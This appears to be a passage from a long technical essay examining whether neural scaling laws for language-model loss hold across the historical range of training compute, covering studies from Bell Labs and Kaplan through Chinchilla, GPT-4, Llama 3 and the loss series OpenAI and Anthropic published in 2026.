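The pure power law and the curve with a floor agree at both ends of the first eight orders of magnitude and differ by at most about 5 percent in between. By 10^16, the curve with a floor is more than 50 percent higher than the pure power law, and by 10^24 it is more than three times as high.

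Researchers could easily detect a gap of 5 percent in a careful set of experiments that used the same data and methods throughout, as the language-model fits of 2022 show. But with an exponent of 0.05, that gap is equivalent to about a threefold difference in compute, so a modest improvement in training methods partway through the record could hide it. The gap also shrinks if the data cover a shorter range. Between 10^4 and 10^8, a straight line with an exponent of 0.044 stays within 1.5 percent of the curve with a floor. Extending that line to 10^24 gives a loss of 0.078, while the curve gives 0.212.

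Better experiments could rule out the pure power law in this example, but not the break at 10^12, which leaves almost no trace in the first eight orders of magnitude. The choice of formula also affects the answer. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, warn that exponents can change with how a network learns or how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives. To choose between the three columns, a forecaster would need information from outside the curve, such as the entropy of the text or the reason gradient descent produces a power law at all.

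## What the record of 24 orders of magnitude consists of

The 24 orders of magnitude come from data on training compute collected by the research institute Epoch AI. Its 2022 dataset, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled, covers 123 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute rises from around 10^2 FLOP for Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built to learn its way through a maze, to around 10^24 FLOP for large language models.

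Newer models have added nearly three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The first model it estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The range from 10^2 to 5 × 10^26 is 24.7 orders of magnitude.

The first 12 orders of magnitude of growth took 58 years, the next nine took the decade ending with GPT-3 in 2020, and about three more came after that. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Compute for the largest models grew faster than that until about 2018, then slowed to about fourfold a year. One possible explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could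 scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP.

Only 19 systems support the trend from 1952 to 2010, which covers half of the 24 orders of magnitude. There are many more recent models, but outsiders have to guess how much compute many of them used. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train, based on comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". An error of that size has little effect on a total of 24 orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal when fitting a loss curve, because with an exponent of 0.05 a tenfold error in compute shifts the expected loss by 11 percent.

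The chart records the amount of computation used, not the error achieved. Sevilla and colleagues treat compute as a proxy for progress in machine learning and cite Kaplan's and Sutton's work to justify this, so citing the chart as evidence for a scaling law is circular.

### The curves that measure error

Researchers have been fitting power laws to prediction error for more than thirty years. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs wanted to find out which of several programs for reading handwritten digits deserved training on a full dataset, without paying to train them all. They assumed that as the number of training examples m grows, the error on new examples falls toward some limit a, and the error on the training examples rises toward the same limit:

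test error ≈ a + b·m^(−α)

training error ≈ a − b·m^(−α)

The average of the two errors then gives the limit, and the speed at which the gap between them closes gives the exponent. A few training runs on small datasets can therefore predict the result of a run on a large one. People still use scaling laws mainly for this kind of compute budgeting. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes them as fundamentally about how to divide scarce compute between model size and data.

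The Bell Labs curves covered less than two orders of magnitude, and their horizontal axis was data, not compute. Theories of learning at the time often predicted an exponent of 1/2 or 1. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, notes that the exponents measured since then have usually been smaller than 1/2.

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained four kinds of program to choose between easily confused words, such as "principle" and "principal". They used up to a billion words of text, while most earlier work had used a million or less. Accuracy kept rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. They did not fit a power law, which would have been hard to distinguish from a logarithm over three orders of magnitude.

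Villalobos dates the modern study of scaling to 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the same test on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, trained models of many sizes on every subset and kept the best result. Error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents ranging from about 0.07 for predicting words to 0.3 or more for images and speech. A better architecture or optimizer reduced the error at every data size but didn't change the exponent, which varied only with the task.

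In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues switched the horizontal axis to compute. They trained transformers on web text, using models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary) and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When nothing else limited the model, loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 in model size and 0.095 in data. The exponent for compute is lower, at 0.050, because a developer has to split each increase in compute between the two. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

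Later that year, Tom Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, ran the same kind of experiment on images, video, mathematics problems and image-caption pairs. The same formula fitted all of them when it included a floor below which the loss cannot fall. The exponents for compute were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, so they cannot be compared with Kaplan's 0.050.

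Two later curves go further. The GPT-3 team fitted an exponent of 0.048 on runs of up to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 150 times the largest run in Kaplan's study. The longest curve appears to be in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and covers about ten orders of magnitude. OpenAI did not publish the numbers behind it, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits curves to points read off the chart.

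| Study | Task | Measure of error | Horizontal axis | Orders covered | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | Handwritten digits | Share misread | Data | Under 2 | Differs by network |
| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Confusable words | Share chosen correctly | Data | About 3 | None fitted |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Language modelling | Cross-entropy | Data | 2 to 3 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
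| | Translation | Cross-entropy | Data | 2 to 3 | 0.13 |
| | Images and speech | Mainly error rates | Data | 2 to 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Web text | Cross-entropy | Compute | 8 | 0.050, no floor |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | Images, video, mathematics | Cross-entropy | Compute | Several, depending on the task | About 0.1 to 0.2, above a floor |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | OpenAI's own code | Bits per word | Compute | 10 | 0.067 with no floor, 0.120 above a floor |

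The GPT-4 curve is weaker evidence for a power law than its length suggests. OpenAI fitted its formula to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the fitted runs cover about six orders of magnitude of compute and GPT-4 lies four orders beyond them. A fit with a floor of 0.92 bits per word explains 99.99 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 96 percent for a pure power law with no floor. The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, falls about sixteenfold over the ten orders, while the total loss falls by a factor of less than five. The longest curve available is therefore good evidence that the line flattens as it approaches a floor, at least for code.

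### Why the pieces do not join

No published study appears to follow one measure of error across all 24 orders of magnitude. Claiming that error has followed a power law over the whole range means combining a chart of compute that covers 24 orders with loss curves that cover at most ten, and assuming that the power law also holds over the rest. GPT-4's loss curve runs from about 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves out about 13 orders below it and more than one above.

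For language, some of the separate results agree. Hestness and colleagues measured error against data, but their results can be converted to compute. They found that the best size for a language model grew roughly as D^0.7, where D is the amount of data. Training compute is proportional to model size times data, so it grew roughly as D^1.7. Dividing their error exponents of 0.07 to 0.09 by 1.7 gives 0.04 to 0.05 for compute, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues found three years later with a different architecture and different text. I find this agreement more persuasive than the chart of 24 orders of magnitude, because two groups measured the slope independently.

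The curves have different heights because the studies measured loss on different text. The slope also depends on how compute is counted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* counts the compute of the same training runs in three standard ways and gets exponents of 0.065, 0.069 and 0.074.

Differences in how compute was counted, along with the floor, contribute to the threefold gap between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) starts from the formula fitted to Chinchilla's results, generates artificial data for models as small as Kaplan's, counts compute as Kaplan did and fits Kaplan's simpler formula. This roughly reproduces Kaplan's lower exponent. Joining the curves therefore requires going back to the original runs and counting everything the same way.

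The systems of the 1950s are a harder problem because they have no loss to convert. Theseus either repeated a learned route through the maze or failed to. Arthur Samuel's checkers program won or lost games, and the Perceptron sorted simple images. Later entries in Epoch AI's record of the largest runs include NetTalk, which learned to pronounce English, ALVINN, which steered a vehicle, and TD-Gammon, which played backgammon. Epoch AI says one might expect different domains to follow different scaling laws, and it could not find a consistent trend for games even in the amount of compute used.

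Training tiny language models today could not fill the gap at the bottom of the range, where 100 FLOP is enough to train only four parameters on four tokens. A simpler task, such as telling apart two kinds of dot pattern, would allow much smaller runs, but a large model would soon reach the lowest possible error. A task suitable for all 24 orders of magnitude would have to let a model with a handful of parameters make progress and still leave a model with a trillion room to improve. Someone could design an artificial task like that, with a supply of patterns that get steadily rarer, but a power law on it would reflect how the designer chose the patterns and would be little evidence about scaling on text or images.

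To count as a "milestone" in Epoch AI's dataset, a system had to advance the state of the art and also be notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. If someone plotted the errors of several of these systems on a shared task, the errors would fall over time because systems that failed to improve on earlier ones are not in the dataset. Compute also rose over time, so the plot would show error falling with compute even if compute made no difference.

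Failed projects are missing too, and so are developers' trial runs before the final one. When fitting its trends, Epoch AI also left out five systems that used unusually little compute for their time. A sceptic would want to look at systems like these, often in new areas such as poker, because they made notable advances with little compute. These omissions are not a fault in a study of how much compute people use, and Sevilla and colleagues warn readers against drawing strong conclusions from the data. The scaling experiments of 2017 and 2020 largely avoid the problem, because the researchers chose the model sizes in advance and trained the whole series themselves.

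Beren Millidge makes the related complaint in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that clear scaling laws exist only for a model's loss on a fixed kind of data, as model size and the amount of that data change. Since GPT-3, people in the industry have used "scaling" to mean adding parameters, then adding data, then improving the data, then reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. All of these have worked, but a result from one is not a data point on the scaling curve of another.

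### What better methods do to a historical curve

Even with one task and one measure of error, a curve drawn through the historical results would be too steep to show the effect of compute alone. The models with more compute also had better architectures, optimizers and training data, which account for part of the improvement.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let G be the number of times further that each FLOP goes with current methods than with the methods at the start. Ignoring the floor, the loss is

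L = A·(G·C)^(−α)

If compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year and G grows by g orders a year, a line through the historical points has an apparent exponent of

α·(1 + g/c)

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate g in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the efficiency of methods could improve with time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. Compute itself grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, if we take the middle of Epoch AI's range. At these rates, a true exponent of 0.05 would look like 0.085 in the historical record. Someone who used the higher figure would expect a tenfold increase in compute to lower the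 loss by 18 percent, but with unchanged methods it would lower it by 11 percent.

The estimate is very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which would put the apparent exponent anywhere between 0.06 and 0.19. The uncertainty probably arises partly because compute grew over the same years that methods improved, so the data include few old methods run at modern scale or new methods run at older, smaller scales. The range of compute is also narrow. About 80 percent of the models with known compute in *Algorithmic progress in language models* used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and outside that range the paper's scaling law differs greatly from earlier ones. Within the range, the exponent for compute is about 1/20 after accounting for better methods, which agrees with Kaplan's experiments.

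Epoch AI estimates that scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. The growth rates above give a share of about 60 percent. By either estimate, compute accounted for most of the improvement, but anyone who expects the historical pace to continue is also assuming that methods will keep improving steadily.

This calculation assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, challenges that assumption. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations and other improvements described in the literature accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

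Most of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a series of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls with a steeper exponent, so its advantage grows with compute. When they extrapolated to large models, the gains came to nearly 7,000-fold. Few of the other innovations they tested gave gains that grew with compute.

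Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05, a new one has an exponent of 0.06, and they perform equally well at some small scale. If the new method's compute then increases by a factor of C, the old method's must increase by a factor of C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, to match it. The old method therefore needs C^0.2 times as much compute as the new one, which is 1.6 times as much after one order of magnitude and ten times as much after five. A researcher who compared the two only at the small scale would conclude that the new method was no better.

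Developers made another gain of this kind in 2022, when they revised how they split compute between model size and data. According to the formula fitted to Chinchilla's results, switching from Kaplan's split to the new one is equivalent to having about 20 percent more compute at one petaflop-day and roughly eleven times more at the scale of GPT-3.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding of Hestness and colleagues that only the task changes the exponent. Their comparisons covered two or three orders of magnitude of data, so they could easily have missed a small difference in slope. Kaplan and colleagues saw a hint of such a difference in 2020, when LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later ones. The older view still looks right for optimizers. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*,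 five optimizers had almost identical exponents at the larger scales, and the better ones only shifted the line down. The 7,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists model tuning, the assumed floor and the choice of dataset as its main sources of uncertainty.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, nobody can divide the historical gains into fixed shares for compute and methods, because the transformer would have helped little without the added compute and made that compute more effective. A line through the record would run from LSTMs at low compute to transformers at high compute, so it would be steeper than the true curve for either architecture.

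The newest part of the record shows the same mixture. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article in Transformer, reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but people did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out Anthropic's December 2026 statement that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply noted that the largest may have used more. Even so, some models within that limit advanced the frontier of AI capabilities with at most a fifth of the compute that Grok 4 had used the year before.

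## Extrapolations that have been tested

Using small training runs to forecast a much larger one before knowing the result is a harder test of a scaling law than fitting it to completed runs. Developers have published only a handful of such forecasts. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), which made the laws famous, contained one of the earliest, a prediction that the laws would have to fail.

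Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at around 10^4 petaflop-days, or roughly 10^24 FLOP. They had found that with ten times the compute, the best model was about five times larger (N ∝ C^0.73) but trained on only about twice as much data (D ∝ C^0.27). They had also found that when data is limited, the lowest achievable loss scales as L ∝ D^(−0.095). Together, these results imply that the lowest achievable loss falls only as C^(−0.03), while their main law has the loss falling as C^(−0.05). The two curves must eventually cross, and beyond that point the main law predicts a lower loss than is achievable with that much data.

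Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the lines cross at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that the parameter count, token count and compute could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Because the lines meet at a narrow angle, doubling the assumed amount of data raises the compute at the crossing about 15-fold. The obvious interpretation was that at least one of the formulas would fail by then. They also conjectured, more boldly, that 1.7 nats was roughly the entropy of language and that a model at the crossing would have learned everything reliable that text can teach.

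GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at the crossing point. GPT-4 used more than 20 times as much compute as the crossing point and Meta's Llama 3 more than 40 times as much, and performance kept improving in both cases. But by then developers had abandoned the split that caused the contradiction. At Llama 3's scale, the 2020 recipe calls for roughly a trillion tokens, and Meta used 15.6 trillion. So nobody has tested the recipe past 10^24 FLOP. The warning was still a good one, because one of the formulas was wrong.

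### Chinchilla

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found the error in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla study. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in several ways. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a U, because the small models lacked capacity and the large ones were trained on too little data. The bottom of the U was the best size for that budget.

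They also fitted a formula to all the runs together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can increase N only by reducing D. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

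N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published values, the best model size grows as C^0.45 and the amount of training data as C^0.55, where C is compute. The experiments at fixed compute budgets gave exponents of almost exactly one half for both. With ten times the compute, model size and data should therefore each grow about threefold, rather than fivefold and twofold as Kaplan estimated.

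DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher, which followed the older practice. To test the new split, Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla. The formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to model size | Loss due to data | Total with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
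| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from a shortage of data, which a bigger model could not fix. As expected, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large standard collection and scored about seven points higher on a broad exam-style benchmark. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets, so the recommendation held over an extrapolation of 2.3 orders of magnitude.

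### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy with Kaplan's results to the learning rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Kaplan's use of a single schedule length would therefore have overstated the loss achievable with short runs.

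Later work found other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the difference in both the split and the exponent to the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which Kaplan and colleagues did not count. One of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million for its vocabulary. In a 48-layer model with a width of 1,600, the vocabulary adds only about 5 percent. From the small model to the large one, the counted size grows 3,750-fold but the full size only about 230-fold. Using the counted size therefore overstates how fast the best model size grows with compute.

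In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's split with new training runs, then changed one thing at a time until they got Chinchilla's. They had to count the computation in the network's last layer, tune the optimizer separately for each model size, and shorten the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should train on 200 million tokens, so its training would end during the warm-up. Gradually lowering the learning rate, DeepMind's own explanation, turned out not to be essential for getting Chinchilla's split.

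The Chinchilla study also contained a fitting error. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI noticed that the fitted formula recommended about 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, while DeepMind's other methods recommended 63 and 67 billion. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would also have required more than 600,000 training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), they recovered the data for about 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The DeepMind team then found that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit.

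The correction supports the recommendation but casts doubt on extrapolations of the loss. At Chinchilla's compute, the new values give a best model of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind had built. But the loss floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and the exponent for compute rises from 0.154 to 0.178. At 10^30 FLOP, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.72 and the corrected one 1.83. The original formula's prediction falls below the corrected floor at around 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Both fits use the same equation and the same training runs. Developers of larger models have not published losses on DeepMind's test text, so there is no direct way to check which floor is more accurate.

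### How a bad split can hide on a good line

GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, a poor split by Chinchilla's standard, yet its loss was close to the 2020 line. This can happen because loss barely changes near the best split. By the corrected formula, a model twice the ideal size at Chinchilla's compute has a loss only 0.005 nats above the minimum. At four times the ideal size, roughly Gopher's case, the difference is 0.02 nats, or 1 percent, which is too small to see on a chart covering eight orders of magnitude.

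But that 1 percent is expensive, because a developer would need about twice the compute to make it up. Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed the flat bottom, and calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20 percent more compute. They took this to mean that the exact size hardly mattered. But it also meant that their data gave little information about the best size, and a small error in the split between model size and data grows with every order of magnitude of compute. If data grow only as C^0.27, the part of the loss due to data eventually falls with an exponent of about 0.10 instead of 0.18, which bends the scaling line.

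The scaling law and the advice drawn from it need separate tests. The 2020 power law held over another two orders of magnitude of compute, but during that time developers who followed the accompanying advice on model size built models much too large for their data.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecast of loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4, described in the model's 2023 technical report. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run, and the final loss fell very close to the curve.

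This tested the floor as well as the power law. Judging by values others have read off OpenAI's chart, a straight line through the smallest and largest of the fitted models would have predicted a loss of a little over 0.8 bits per word for GPT-4. The actual loss was about 1.2, so a pure power law would have been badly wrong after four more orders of magnitude of compute. The fit that included a floor predicted the loss correctly.

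Meta published two forecasts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The first was of the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Using budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, Meta fitted a power law for the best number of tokens and extrapolated it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. The published formula, with its exponent rounded to 0.53, gives only about 10 trillion tokens at that budget, so a difference of less than 0.01 in the exponent changes the recommended number of tokens by more than half. Meta also found that the U-shaped curves of loss against model size at a fixed budget flattened as the budget grew, and concluded that the exact size mattered little. It trained only one model at the full scale, so it could not check whether 402 billion parameters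 was the best size.

Meta did check the other forecast, which was of Llama 3's score on a benchmark of school science questions. It used the small models to predict how much probability Llama 3 would give to the correct answers, then converted this into a score with the help of its older Llama 2 models. The predicted score was slightly too low. The forecast covers error on one set of answers, so it is narrower than a forecast of loss on general text.

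| Forecast | Largest run behind it (FLOP) | Target (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's line extended to GPT-3 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 | 2.2 | Small deviation |
| Chinchilla's split | 3 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^23 | 2.3 | Smaller model won, as predicted |
| GPT-4's loss | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 | Very close |
| Llama 3's benchmark answers | 10^22 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.6 | Slightly underestimated |

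These results are impressive, and they justify Lambert's confidence about a couple more orders of magnitude. But companies chose to publish them after they knew the outcome. A laboratory would have had little reason to announce a forecast that missed badly, and OpenAI gave no numerical error for its successful one. The longest extrapolation in the table is four orders of magnitude, half as many as Patel's Believer expects the trend to cover next. In each case the developer could also keep methods and data much the same between the small runs and the large one, which is not true of forecasts decades ahead.

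### Disappointment in 2024

Since Llama 3, the leading companies have published much less about how their largest runs compared with forecasts, and the evidence has mostly come from leaks. Understanding AI's December 2024 article *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the main ones. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

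The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account of Opus. It reported that Anthropic had finished the model, that the model had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could move most of the large model's abilities into the smaller one, it had little commercial reason to sell the large one.

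None of these reports gave the actual loss or the loss the company had predicted, so they don't show whether any run missed its scaling curve.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each half-step in the company's version numbers had meant about ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI put GPT-4's loss on the company's own code at about 0.91. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives GPT-4.5's loss as 0.876, which is almost 4 percent lower. A power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor predicts an 11 percent fall for ten times the compute. The curve with a floor that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 implies a fall of 5 or 6 percent for the next tenfold increase. If Karpathy's figure is about right, GPT-4.5 fell somewhat short of the GPT-4 curve, but by much less than it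 fell short of the power law with no floor.

Even this comparison is shaky, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the published losses may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokens are 5 percent longer on average. A model that predicts the text exactly as well as before then has a 5 percent higher loss per token, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96, and GPT-4.5's improvement would be a respectable 8 percent rather than a mediocre 4.

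### OpenAI's series of losses

OpenAI published the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as part of a series in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits below which the loss may not fall until they can monitor models better. Anthropic responded with its own series on 4 December. The table shows selected values from both series, and the more precise ones are taken from 机器之心's report.

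| Company | Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| | Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
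| | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| | Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| | Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses on OpenAI's curve by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

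The horizontal axis of this curve is time, and OpenAI did not publish the compute for each model, so we can't tell from it whether scaling ran out in the first part and came back in the second. If the company kept its training runs at a similar size for two years, the loss would level off even under a perfect power law.

gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that people in the field widely believe OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks the default explanation for the acceleration should be that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up quickly on hardware it already had. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a smaller part to AI automating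 the work.

A rough calculation also supports the idea of a delay. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for notable models, an exponent of 0.05 lowers the loss by about 7 percent a year, or 0.05 to 0.07 at these levels. OpenAI's loss fell much more slowly at first and much faster later, but from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra it fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year. The match may well be luck, because the calculation ignores the floor, which would slow the fall, and better methods, which would speed it up.

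Because the floor is unknown, the compute cannot be worked out from the losses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that drop would require about 36 times more compute. With an exponent of 0.12 and a floor of 0.6, it would require about 235 times more. Better methods could also account for any part of the drop.

The test data are also a problem, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code. A company can lower this loss without using more compute by training on more or better code, but that might not lower the loss on novels or news.

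### Could the steep fall be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. A small test set is a problem if newer training data happen to contain something close to it, such as later versions of the same programs. The loss would then drop because the model had already seen nearly the same code.

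Two results suggest that at least part of the fall is real. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless Microsoft also trained on OpenAI's code, it reached a loss far below GPT-4.5's without any leak. The loss of Anthropic's models, measured on different data, has also fallen a good deal since early 2025.

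Neither fact rules out a smaller distortion, which would still matter to anyone trying to estimate an exponent.

### Anthropic's series and the missing compute

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the company's reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. Anthropic's loss values look much lower than OpenAI's, but Kaplan cautions that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

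The loss of Anthropic's models fell by an average of about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at much the same rate from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Measuring from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November instead gives about twice the rate, 0.043 a year, but this mixes a release date with an internal one. Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, a month before it released Opus 5.5 with a loss of 0.243, so an internal model will appear ahead of a curve based on releases.

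Kaplan also gives reasons to be careful with any published loss. A developer can make the loss look worse, without necessarily making the finished product worse, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or formatting the test text differently from the training text. Companies have had little reason to do this on purpose so far, but they also make such changes for ordinary engineering reasons, and losses from different generations of models are then not quite comparable.

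Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP is the closest either company has come to disclosing training compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, and says training compute is therefore now a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than its loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

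In the formula, better algorithms lower A, so the loss can fall while C stays constant. A series produced this way is compatible with almost any exponent. "Most models" and "less than 10^26" are also too vague to place a single point on a curve. The person most closely associated with the compute law now plays down training compute, which is consistent with the 2020 study because that study held methods fixed and varied compute, while Anthropic has been changing its methods.

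METR investigated from inside Anthropic why the company's progress has sped up. Its November 2026 report, described in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably accounts for more of the acceleration than everything else combined, including larger training runs. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version of the report, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated the causes.

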